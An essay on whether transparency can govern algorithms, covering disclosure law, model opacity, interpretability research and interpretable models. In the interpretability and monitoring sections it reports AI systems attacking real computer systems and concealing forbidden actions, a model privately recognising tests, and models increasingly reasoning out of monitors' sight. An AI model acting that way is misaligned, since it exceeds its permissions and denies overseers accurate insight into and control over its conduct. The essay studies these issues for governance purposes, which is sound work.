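# Is transparency an adequate principle for governing algorithms?

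## What does it mean to make an algorithm transparent?

Algorithmic transparency is the principle that organisations should make information about their algorithms available to people outside the teams that run them. This information can range from the fact that an algorithm is in use to how it works and why it produced a particular result. *Transparency in artificial intelligence* (Larsson and Heintz, 2020) cites a review of 84 ethical guidelines for AI in which transparency was the most common principle. The opposite of transparency is opacity, and an algorithm is opaque to anyone who cannot understand it. It may be opaque because its owner keeps it secret, because the person looking at it lacks the skill to read it, or because it is too complex for anyone to follow.

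Advocates of transparency usually expect that people who can see how an algorithm works will understand it, and that people who understand it can hold its operators to account. Critics doubt both expectations.

### Algorithms, models and parameters

An algorithm is a series of steps for solving a problem or reaching a defined result. In *Algorithmic Accountability* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2014), the journalism scholar Nicholas Diakopoulos gives long division and a dinner recipe as examples that people carry out themselves. Disputes over transparency concern algorithms that run on computers, each of which can affect millions of people.

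Engineers building a short-video app could write all its steps by hand, telling it to collect today's clips from the accounts a user follows, sort them with the newest first and play the top one. Anyone who read those instructions would know what the app will do. More likely, the engineers will use machine learning, in which a computer works out a rule from examples. They gather records of past viewing, each showing what a clip was about, who saw it and whether that person watched to the end. They then set up a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at more or less arbitrary values. For each record, the computer uses the formula to guess whether the viewer finished the clip, compares the guess with what happened, and slightly adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have made the guess less wrong. This process, called training, sets the parameters without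 anyone at the company choosing their individual values. The formula with its final parameters is a machine-learning model.

Training a model still requires judgement. De Laat (2017) explains in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* that engineers commonly hold back about a fifth of the data and stop training when the model's errors on those unseen records begin to rise, because from then on it is only memorising the examples. Most training methods take the best available step at each point, with no guarantee of reaching the best possible model. De Laat therefore compares the work to engineering, as a search for a solution that is good enough.

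The video app as a whole is a recommender system, which is software that selects and orders the posts, videos or products a person sees. It usually makes several predictions about each clip and combines them into one score using a set of ranking weights. Suppose the models predict a 30 per cent chance that a viewer will like clip A and a 1 per cent chance that she will reply to it. For clip B, the chances are 10 per cent and 5 per cent. If the company counts a like as 1 and a reply as 10, clip A scores 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 and clip B scores 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.60, so B plays first. If a reply counts as 2, A scores 0.32 and B scores 0.20, so A plays first. People choose the ranking weights, which may fit on a page, while training sets the models' parameters, which may run into the billions. A company could publish either without disclosing the other.

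### What an operator can disclose, and to whom

The least an operator can disclose is that it uses an algorithm. Many people do not know even this. Diakopoulos notes in *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision-making* that in the mid-2010s most of the public did not know that an algorithm chose what appeared in Facebook's news feed. An operator can go further and disclose the code, parameters and training data. Or it can keep all of that private and give the reasons for a single decision, as a bank does when it writes to a rejected applicant.

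People who work on algorithmic transparency tend to want much more than code disclosed. Diakopoulos convened about 50 journalists and academics at Columbia University in 2015 to discuss what news organisations might reveal about their algorithms. Their ideas fell into five groups: the people involved and their aims, the data, the model, the accuracy of its inferences, and whether an algorithm is used at all. Larsson and Heintz found a similar range in a later report on "algorithmic transparency", which recommended seven topics. Only one was the algorithm itself, and the rest included data, goals, compliance and use.

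Who receives the information matters as much as what is disclosed. De Laat distinguishes the general public, the individuals a decision affects, and oversight bodies such as regulators or expert panels, and insists that anyone demanding transparency specify which of them it is for. Training data may reveal a bias against women to a regulator, but publishing the same data online may expose the private lives of everyone in it. A tax authority that published its profile of likely evaders would help evaders avoid matching it. De Laat starts by considering total transparency for everybody and ends by recommending full transparency only for oversight bodies, at least for predictive models built by machine learning. He is much less worried about sites that rank hotels from guests' reviews, where the data are the reviews, the formula is a simple weighted sum, and hoteliers raise their scores by making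 real improvements such as cleaning the rooms.

### Where the ideal comes from

In *Seeing without knowing*, the communication scholar Mike Ananny and the AI researcher Kate Crawford (2018) reconstruct the reasoning behind the ideal of transparency before criticizing it. The idea is that observing a system gives insight, which yields the knowledge needed to govern and control it. In the case of the video app, a researcher would read the ranking weights, notice that a reply counts ten times as much as a like, conclude that the app rewards clips that start arguments, and persuade a regulator to intervene. The reasoning also assumes that each further disclosure brings the observer closer to the truth. Larsson and Heintz trace some of this reasoning's appeal to ordinary language, which treats knowing as a kind of seeing. People speak of a clear account, of being in the dark and of black boxes,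 so transparency sounds good before anyone has asked what it achieves.

Transparency is an old legal idea. Sweden's Freedom of the Press Act of 1766 gave publishers a statutory right to see government records. In the 1790s the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham offered a theory to support it: "the more strictly we are watched, the better we behave." The United States passed its Freedom of Information Act in 1966, and requesters eventually used it to seek formulas as well as files. Diakopoulos recounts a case, decided in 1992, in which the Federal Highway Administration fought to keep secret how it computed safety ratings for carriers. It lost and had to reveal how it weighted the factors.

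Credit reporting brought the idea to private companies. According to *The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA)*, a history by the US privacy group EPIC, by the 1960s investigators for the credit bureaus were collecting neighbours' gossip about people's drinking and sex lives, and some invented damaging details. A file might record that a shop had sued someone for non-payment but omit how the case ended. Consumers had no right to see their files until the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which also gave them the right to have errors corrected. In 1974 Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, and in 1976 it added a duty to explain refusals. Under the section of the U.S. Code headed *Scope of prohibition*, a creditor must give a rejected applicant a statement of "the specific reasons". A 2003 law required the bureaus to disclose the credit score too,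 but EPIC notes that companies still do not publish the formula behind it. The oldest American regime for transparency in automated scoring therefore discloses the inputs, the result and the reasons, but not the algorithm.

Two writers did most to extend the argument to algorithms in general. Diakopoulos urged journalists to investigate algorithms as they would any other holder of power. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale gave the subject its best-known image, the black box. His book *The Black Box Society* (2015) describes finance and internet companies that watch the public closely while hiding their own methods behind complexity and legal secrecy. In January 2017, the US policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, issued a statement of principles (EduTech Wiki, *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability*). One principle makes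 institutions responsible for the decisions of the algorithms they use, even when nobody can explain in detail how those algorithms reach their results, so the council already accepted that an explanation might not always be available.

### The case for transparency

Defenders of transparency first argue that it deters misconduct. Pasquale complains that self-serving and reckless conduct was common in the firms he studied and easy to hide in secret code, and that the public learned of it mainly through leaks, whistleblowers and lawsuits. Managers who expect outsiders to inspect a system have a reason to fix its problems first. Similarly, Diakopoulos argues that engineers may feel more responsible for an algorithm with their names on it.

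Disclosure also lets people challenge information about them that they could not otherwise see. New York City's education department had used a statistical model since 2007 to rank about 15 per cent of its teachers, and news organisations obtained the scores through a freedom-of-information request. According to Columbia Journalism Review, analysis of the scores showed a correlation of only 24 per cent between those the same teacher received for different pupils or classes, which suggests that the model was measuring a lot of noise. The ranking criteria remained unavailable, so outsiders could show that something was wrong but could not identify the cause. Still, the disclosure gave teachers an argument against the rankings that they had lacked while the scores were secret.

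Without disclosure, the public has to take the operator's word. Diakopoulos cites an academic review of the models that the US Social Security Administration used to forecast life expectancy and the solvency of its funds. The reviewers found systematic errors that made the funds look healthier than better estimates would have. An agency may make such a mistake in good faith, and outsiders could not catch it without access to how the forecasts were made or how accurate past forecasts had been.

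Defenders of transparency take a more modest position than their critics sometimes acknowledge. Diakopoulos thinks that publishing complete source code is "overkill in many if not most cases". He would rather have error rates and benchmark results, which he compares to crash tests and restaurant inspections. A carmaker discloses how a car performed without releasing the engineering drawings, and a city publishes a restaurant's hygiene score without its recipes. He expects organisations to use voluntary disclosure to manage their image, so he looks to regulation to make them disclose information that embarrasses them. Pasquale calls transparency "only the first step" towards companies whose important decisions are fair and open to criticism.

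### Ten limitations

Ananny and Crawford argue that even this first step can achieve less than it seems to offer, and they list ten limitations. Exposure may have no effect on people powerful enough to withstand the shame. It can do harm by invading privacy or exposing vulnerable groups to intimidation. An organisation can use disclosure to conceal information, as when it answers a records request with hundreds of reams of paper. Talk of transparency can suggest a false choice between complete secrecy and complete openness. Transparency leaves individuals to find and interpret the information, as though they were ideal consumers in a perfect market. It does not reliably create trust. Professionals guard their expertise, and may appear open while withholding what matters. People often need to experiment with a system to understand it, not just see it. Some systems are hard to understand even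 for their builders, who have complete access to them. Systems also change, so the full code and data would show a system only as it was at one moment.

Some of these objections are stronger than others. The worries about privacy, paper floods and false choices apply to careless disclosure, and defenders such as Diakopoulos, with his crash-test scores, have largely answered them. It is harder to design disclosure that works when a system's own engineers cannot explain it, when the system has changed since the disclosure, or when the audience has no power to act on what it learns. Ananny and Crawford accept that looking inside a system can bring insight and that access to code may be necessary, but they deny that disclosure is ever sufficient. They would examine the whole socio-technical system, meaning the algorithm together with the people, data, rules and organisations that determine what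 it does in practice.

### From disclosure to accountability

Much of the disagreement is about how transparency relates to accountability, and people often use the two words interchangeably. The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability more strictly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor need not be punished, but punishment must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. Bovens calls open government a very important prerequisite for accountability because transparency can give a forum the facts it needs, but transparency does not by itself create a forum.

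A 2007 US law required the federal government to report on its own data mining. In its 2012 report, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence said it had done none during the reporting period. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden later gave a conflicting picture of data mining at the National Security Agency, according to Columbia Journalism Review. The law had led to a disclosure, but no one enforced the law.

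EU lawmakers tried to supply both in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the main European law on online platforms. The European Commission describes its duties as tiered, from basic rules for all intermediary services to special rules for very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the top tier on 31 August 2026 and gave them until the end of December to comply, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires all but the smallest platforms to state the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. These are the most significant criteria for suggesting content, not the trained numbers inside a model. Articles 34 to 40 of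 the *Digital Services Act* require the largest services to assess the risks they create, submit to independent audits and give researchers access to data. These services must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user, according to the European Parliament's summary. The Commission acts as the forum and can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*.

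Transparency is adequate for governing a particular algorithm if disclosure alone meets three conditions. It must give the person who receives it an understanding of the algorithm, it must stay true for as long as people rely on it, and someone must be able to act on it by contesting a decision, leaving the service or imposing a penalty. If disclosure fails one of these conditions, the algorithm goes ungoverned in that respect unless another safeguard compensates.

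A crash-test rating is useful to a car buyer because she can understand it without knowing anything about crumple zones, the car on sale matches the one tested, and she can buy a safer model from another dealer. Useful disclosure is harder for a video app. A viewer who learns that the app gives replies a weight of 10 still cannot tell which clips she will see, because the weight multiplies predictions from a model she cannot read. The company may also change the weight next week, and if all her friends post there, she may have no alternative.

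## What do computer scientists not understand about their own systems?

The engineers behind the video app are not much better placed than its viewers to understand its predictive model. They wrote the code that trained the model and can look up any of its parameters, but they usually cannot say why it expects one viewer to finish a clip and another to skip it. Developers admit to similar ignorance about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic introduces its research on these models by saying that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Engineers do know a great deal about these systems, though, and whether disclosure can help depends on exactly what they don't know.

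### Three sources of opacity

*How the machine "thinks"* (2016), by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, divides opacity into three kinds, caused by secrecy, lack of skill and complexity. Burrell describes the complexity as a mismatch between "mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality" and the way human beings reason.

A model's dimensions are the quantities it uses. Anyone can draw a lending rule with two dimensions as a line on paper, with approvals on one side and refusals on the other, but nobody can picture the equivalent boundary in a thousand dimensions. Training also doesn't favour parameters that match ideas people have words for.

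Disclosure solves only the problem of secrecy. It does not teach anyone to read code, but it lets people take the code to someone who can, and one journalist or regulator's engineer may read it on behalf of thousands. Disclosure does not resolve the mismatch, even for expert readers. The developer's own staff have had the code, the data and the parameters from the beginning and know how to read them, but they still cannot explain the results.

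The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, describes a case in which everyone involved was an expert. Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider register 600 million particle collisions a second, and software discards all but about 100. A group of physicists considered using deep learning, a form of machine learning, to do the sorting. It would be faster than the existing software, but nobody would be able to reconstruct why it kept one collision and discarded another. Some physicists called the change "a nightmare" because they wanted to check the procedure that was deleting nearly all their evidence.

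### A score with reasons and a network without them

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on three factors and lends to anyone who reaches 620:

score = 600 + 10 × (years of on-time payments) − 2 × (percentage of credit limit in use) − 15 × (credit applications in the past year)

An applicant has eight years of on-time payments, uses 45 per cent of her limit and has applied for credit twice this year. She scores 600 + 80 − 90 − 30 = 560, and the bank turns her down. US credit law requires the bank to give reasons, which it could copy straight from this sum. The largest deduction was 90 points for her credit use. If she cut that to 15 per cent, she would lose only 30 points for it and score 620. The formula is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough that a person can directly follow how the inputs lead to the output.

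A neural network treats the same facts differently. It consists of layers of many small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds up the results and passes on the total, often replacing a negative total with zero. A simple example has only two units and omits the credit applications to keep the arithmetic short. Unit A adds the applicant's years of on-time payments to her credit use, measured in tens of per cent. Unit B subtracts the credit use from the years and gives zero if the result is negative. The score is A plus three times B.

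An applicant with eight years of payments who uses 40 per cent of her limit gets 12 from unit A and 4 from unit B, so she scores 12 + 3 × 4 = 24. At 50 per cent she would score 13 + 3 × 3 = 22. A newcomer with one year of payments who uses 40 per cent gets 5 from unit A and nothing from unit B, so he scores 5. At 50 per cent he would score 6. The same increase in borrowing lowers her score by two points and raises his by one. No single parameter represents the effect of credit use, because that effect depends on which units are active, which in turn depends on the applicant's other circumstances.

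With two units, a reader can still work out the pattern and put it into words. Now suppose the bank's network takes in 300 facts about each applicant and passes them through three layers of 1,000 units, with every unit connected to all those in the layer before. It has about 2.3 million parameters, which would fill some 4,600 pages at 500 to a page. A model with a trillion parameters would fill two billion pages. Someone with the bank's 4,600 pages and enough time could calculate any applicant's score exactly, but would not learn why the applicant received it.

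A system can be opaque even when every step of its calculation is open to view. The philosopher Paul Humphreys suggested that a computation would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a person to examine each step. Creel replies that the checking might take longer than a lifetime. Even a reader who finished would not know how the steps combine to produce the result or how much each contributed. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton sets a stricter standard, under which a person must be able to work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. Creel objects that one path through a program may reveal little about the others. For example, someone who traced only the newcomer's scores in the two-unit network would conclude that borrowing helps everybody.

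### Knowing the algorithm, the code and the run

Creel divides transparency into three forms, each a kind of knowledge and not just access to information. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data used.

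People can understand a system's formula, its code, or the reason for a particular decision without understanding the others. A bank's credit manager may know the three-factor formula but not know that the program treats a missing payment history as zero years. A programmer who has checked every line of the code may not know that the program refused an applicant yesterday because of debts owed by someone with the same name.

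Creel gives examples from science. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model in two standard software packages, compared the results and discovered coding errors that their field had not noticed. They knew the algorithm but not everything about how the code carried it out. Cosmic rays can corrupt the data in a telescope's electronics during a balloon flight, and no one would discover this by reading the code. Reading the code also wouldn't show what is wrong with a score that predicts reoffending from past arrests if police arrest one racial group more readily than another for the same crimes, because one has to know how the data came about.

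Functional transparency can fail even when people write every line of code. Scientists build climate models by joining sub-models of clouds, oceans, ice and vegetation, and they use kludges, local fixes with no theoretical justification, to make the parts work together. After enough kludges, the program may no longer follow the algorithm its designers intended.

Machine learning adds a difficulty because it involves two algorithms. Engineers choose the first, which trains the model, and training produces the second, which turns inputs into outputs. Creel describes an extreme case, genetic programming, in which a computer generates many small programs, tests them, and repeatedly recombines and mutates the most successful. People can understand this process perfectly and still be unable to follow the long, unintuitive program it produces.

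For a large model, engineers usually have run transparency, or could have it if they kept good records. They can save the input, note which version of the parameters was in use and on what hardware, and retrace the calculation. They have only partial structural transparency, because they know how the code multiplies and adds through the layers but not how much each unit matters to the result. They have functional transparency for the training procedure but not for the trained model. A law that forced them to disclose everything they had would not produce this missing knowledge, because nobody in the company has it.

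### Looking for the missing algorithm

Interpretability research tries to supply that knowledge by studying a model's internal workings. Its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, aims to reverse-engineer a model by identifying which units and connections are responsible for which tasks.

Early researchers found that single units in a network, called neurons, seemed to do several unrelated jobs. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls a famous neuron in an image model that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, superposition, was that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated ideas where they do not interfere with each other. On that view, studying the neurons directly had little point, so researchers trained a second model, often a sparse autoencoder, to approximate what the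 network would look like with those ideas separated, and studied that instead.

Experts came to disagree about how far interpretability research could go. According to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Google DeepMind researchers announced in March 2025 that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was optimistic about achieving an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. By December, the DeepMind team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering as its main focus. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team now tries to solve specific safety problems and measures whether its methods help.

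Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Its main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that a complete account has proven difficult and that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within 18 months. The team also changed its focus because Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to this behaviour.

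The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into words. As a language model processes text, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations, which mean nothing to a human reader. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to turn a list of activations into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about what the activations encode. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the activations represented the situation as a test, although the model's output did not mention this.

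Such a description may still be wrong, because the training rewards it for being useful to the other copy, not for being faithful or clear to people. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods. Another tool, the Jacobian lens, picks out concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. A model that has to name the currency of the country whose capital is Lima might represent "Peru" without writing it down. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe, as a preliminary result, an improved version that finds such intermediate steps more reliably, largely by discarding groups of measurements that give poor readings. Anthropic already runs monitors that build on tools for reading activations, but Lindsey does not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

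Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more hopeful about understanding whole networks. His working hypothesis is that researchers misread their early evidence for superposition. When they first studied the image model InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in the model's size or training data. He believes researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters.

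*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives this view some support. Shone and Dunlap used single neurons from language models to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than a keyword search but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also examined methods meant to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge about hacking, and found that most seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer could therefore sincerely but wrongly announce that its model no longer contained this knowledge.

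Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, describing each one would not provide functional transparency. Researchers would still have to explain how billions of them work together, and Creel finds the same difficulty in tracing a program step by step.

They would also have to rule out explanations that only look convincing. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The results suggested that parts of its brain were responding to the people's emotions, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for the chance that some would come out positive by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in AI. Several influential methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks that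 have learned nothing because their parameters are still random. The paper recommends that researchers test every explanation against explicit alternatives and state how uncertain it is. A regulator would be wise to ask for the same before relying on an interpretability result in a company's disclosure.

### Reasoning that models no longer write down

Engineers have had an easier way to follow many language models, which write out their reasoning in a "chain of thought" before they answer. A person or another AI model can check this text for signs of trouble. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, treats it as one source of evidence about a system's "monitorability". AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which observers can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

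This source of evidence is getting weaker. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties on which monitoring depends are declining in the models the institute tests before release. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are declining "faster than we anticipated".

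Part of the explanation is that newer models can solve harder problems without written working. The Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved without written working mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that any earlier model solved this way would take the student about six minutes. Newer models are also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, and has no figures on how often models do it in ordinary use.

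Developers have noticed the same trend. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than its predecessor's. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. On this evidence, a company that published all of its model's written reasoning would be disclosing a shrinking share of what determines the model's answers.

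### What engineers know and what remains unknown

The makers of a large model know its architecture, its training procedure and the value of every parameter. They can measure how often it answers test questions correctly. They can sometimes use interpretability tools to detect a particular concept in its activations or trace a particular behaviour to some of its causes.

Computer scientists do not know the algorithm that a model learned in training, and methods that explain single decisions afterward do not reveal it. Without knowing the algorithm, engineers cannot be sure how the model will respond to inputs that nobody has tried. Testing cannot fully remove this uncertainty, because the number of possible inputs is unlimited. Creel notes that for some programs there may be no way to predict the output without running them.

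Researchers also do not know whether a short account of how a large model works is possible. Humphreys describes processes in which so many things happen at once that their interaction is "its own simplest description". If large models are like that, any summary brief enough for a person to read would leave out something that affects the results. Cammarata's findings count against this possibility, and the computer scientist Joshua Kroll denies that any system is wholly inscrutable. However, nobody has yet produced a complete account of a large language model.

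## Is the lack of understanding unavoidable or a choice?

Kroll's *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018) argues that engineers who say nobody can understand their system are focusing too much on its inner workings. People chose the system for a task and judged it good enough to use, and a regulator can ask for their reasons even if nobody can explain the parameters. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that in many of the cases where opaque models make important decisions, a model that people can understand would do just as well. If either is right, organisations could avoid much of their ignorance about the systems they use.

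### Understanding a system through its purpose

Kroll starts with design. He says that to understand a technology, people should find out what its makers built it to do, how they built it and why they chose that way over others. Engineers set requirements and reject alternatives, and a responsible organisation records these decisions. In aviation and other safety-critical fields, developers also write an assurance case, a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that the system works as intended. Kroll calls the knowledge in such records intensional understanding, after the logician's term for defining a collection by a rule instead of a list.

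These records often don't reach the people who need them, and designers cannot foresee everything. Kroll therefore also wants outsiders to gain extensional understanding of a system by studying its inputs, outputs and outcomes. His example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS's results and found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones.

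An advertising company may find it hard to say why one person saw one advert, but it spends heavily on its system because the system attracts clicks and makes money. The company therefore has a standard of success and evidence that the system meets it. Every operator has judged, however informally, whether its system works well enough to use, and the law can make it state and defend that judgement. Kroll admits that some organisations apply machine learning to data without considering what the results should capture. He calls the use of inadequate technology "malpractice", and points out that the law punishes careless doctors although they cannot foresee every outcome either.

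A bank with an opaque lending network could meet much of this demand. It could record that the network is meant to predict missed payments, that it made fewer errors than a simple formula on 50,000 past loans, and that the bank left out postcodes because they might stand in for race. A regulator could question each decision. A rejected applicant still would not learn why the bank refused her. But Kroll does not think a right to individual explanations would solve the problem, partly because such explanations would not reveal unfairness between groups.

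Judging whether a system is adequate without knowing how it works is harder than Kroll suggests. He imagines a credit model that learns that well-dressed borrowers repay their loans, and says reviewers should reject it because nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy. Reviewers could easily do so if clothing were a column in the bank's table, but if the bank had trained the model on video interviews, they might never find out that it was using clothes.

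Large language models are an even harder case. Kroll wrote about software that people build or operate "for a specific purpose", but one chatbot may draft a tenancy letter, debug a program and discuss a user's symptoms within an hour. Engineers normally test software against a specification, but nobody can write a full specification for a product that answers whatever people ask. Kroll's description of irresponsible development, applying machine learning without deciding what the system is for, is uncomfortably close to how developers train general-purpose models.

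Part of Kroll's argument still holds. A hospital that uses a chatbot to summarise patients' notes has given it a purpose, and a regulator can ask how often the summaries omit an allergy and why the hospital accepts that rate. The developer has also judged the model safe enough to release. Kroll notes that engineers in safety-critical fields start from properties that must always hold, such as a plane's control surface moving whenever the pilot operates the control. An AI developer could commit to a similar property, such as its model never helping anyone make a nerve agent. Aircraft engineers can add a spare actuator and know why it helps, but a developer who does not know the algorithm its model has learned can only test the property on a sample of requests.

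### Choosing a model that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls on organisations to use interpretable models for decisions that can seriously harm people. She counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret.

Rudin's best-known evidence is a comparison of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, with three simple rules. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. They predict no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, the rules and COMPAS gave false alarms at similar rates and missed similar shares of the people who were later arrested.

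The rules look like something a police officer might have jotted down, but a machine-learning program called CORELS found them. It looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the accuracy that the user will sacrifice to make the list one rule shorter. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it corrects at least 1 per cent of the cases. A laptop that checked every possible list might not finish before the end of the universe. CORELS uses mathematical theorems to dismiss most lists without checking them, and it solved the Florida problem in under a minute.

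Short rules also reduce the chance of clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, the chance of at least one error on a form with 130 entries is 1 − 0.99<sup>130</sup>, or about 73 per cent. With only age, sex and prior offences to enter, it is about 3 per cent. Judges who can read the rules can see which factors are left out. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this.

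However, COMPAS is a poor test of whether complex models are necessary. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin acknowledges that it would apparently be interpretable if its owner published it, so its opacity comes from secrecy rather than complexity. Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid is better evidence. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. Her team improved performance much more by interpreting the results and correcting mistakes they found in the data.

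### How much accuracy interpretability costs

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, particularly for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age, income and past arrests. In recent comparisons on tables, the interpretable model is usually the explainable boosting machine (EBM). It learns a curve for each column, showing for example how the score changes with age, and adds the curves together with some terms for pairs of columns, so a person can inspect every part of the sum.

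In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) found that the EBM performed almost as well as the best opaque model. They used ten models to identify which of 442,067 respondents to a US health survey had ever had a heart attack. They scored each model by the probability that it would rank a random respondent who had had a heart attack above a random respondent who had not. The EBM scored 0.8430 and the best opaque model 0.8440. The choice of data mattered far more. Removing two items that gave away an existing diagnosis lowered every model's score by about 0.05, fifty times the gap between the EBM and the best opaque model.

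The EBM also helped them investigate a bias. It detected 89.0 per cent of men's heart attacks but only 75.4 per cent of women's. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced the average gap from about 13 percentage points to 4. A gap remained because other answers partly stood in for sex. When the team also adjusted the baseline score for each sex, the gap fell to about one point. Separate thresholds for men and women worked about equally well, even with an opaque model, so the repair did not require an interpretable one. But the EBM let the researchers see how sex combined with age, general health and smoking in its scores.

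Results on other tables are less favourable to Rudin. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on 51 datasets and rated them with the Elo system used in chess. The EBM scored 1,292 and the best opaque model 1,569, which means the opaque model should win on about 83 per cent of datasets. Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins but not by how much, so the benchmark also reports "improvability". *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines this as the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than the model's, averaged over datasets. It was 14.4 per cent for the EBM and 6.4 per cent for the best opaque model.

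The opaque models have improved since then. Many of the leaders are now tabular foundation models, which developers train in advance on large numbers of tables, often artificial ones. When Cheng, Gao and colleagues published *TabAbax* (2026), their model ranked only eleventh among 99 methods, with a rating of 1,676, and the EBM was well below it. Ratings from different years are not strictly comparable, because the methods being compared have changed.

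On a particular task, an interpretable model may perform as well as an opaque one, or nearly as well. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports scores of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an interpretable model, on the same measure as the heart study. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes the EBM as about as accurate as XGBoost, a popular opaque method. Researchers are also building interpretable neural networks. One of them, *XNNTab* (2025), matched XGBoost on some datasets and fell slightly short on others.

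Interpretable models lose much more accuracy on images, sound and free text than on tabular data. A single pixel, unlike a column headed "income", means almost nothing to a person, so a readable rule about pixels would be of little use. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, although she thinks developers can build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. A lender that scores applicants from a table can therefore often choose a model it understands with little loss of accuracy. A company that wants a chatbot has no interpretable alternative, because no list of rules or set of curves can hold a conversation. It can only choose whether to use a chatbot and for what.

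### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London thinks that a general demand for interpretable models in medicine would harm patients, because a less accurate test leaves more of them with the wrong diagnosis. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century and are still uncertain how it works. Plausible explanations have also misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. London argues that careful testing is a better guide than an explanation when doctors know little about the underlying causes.

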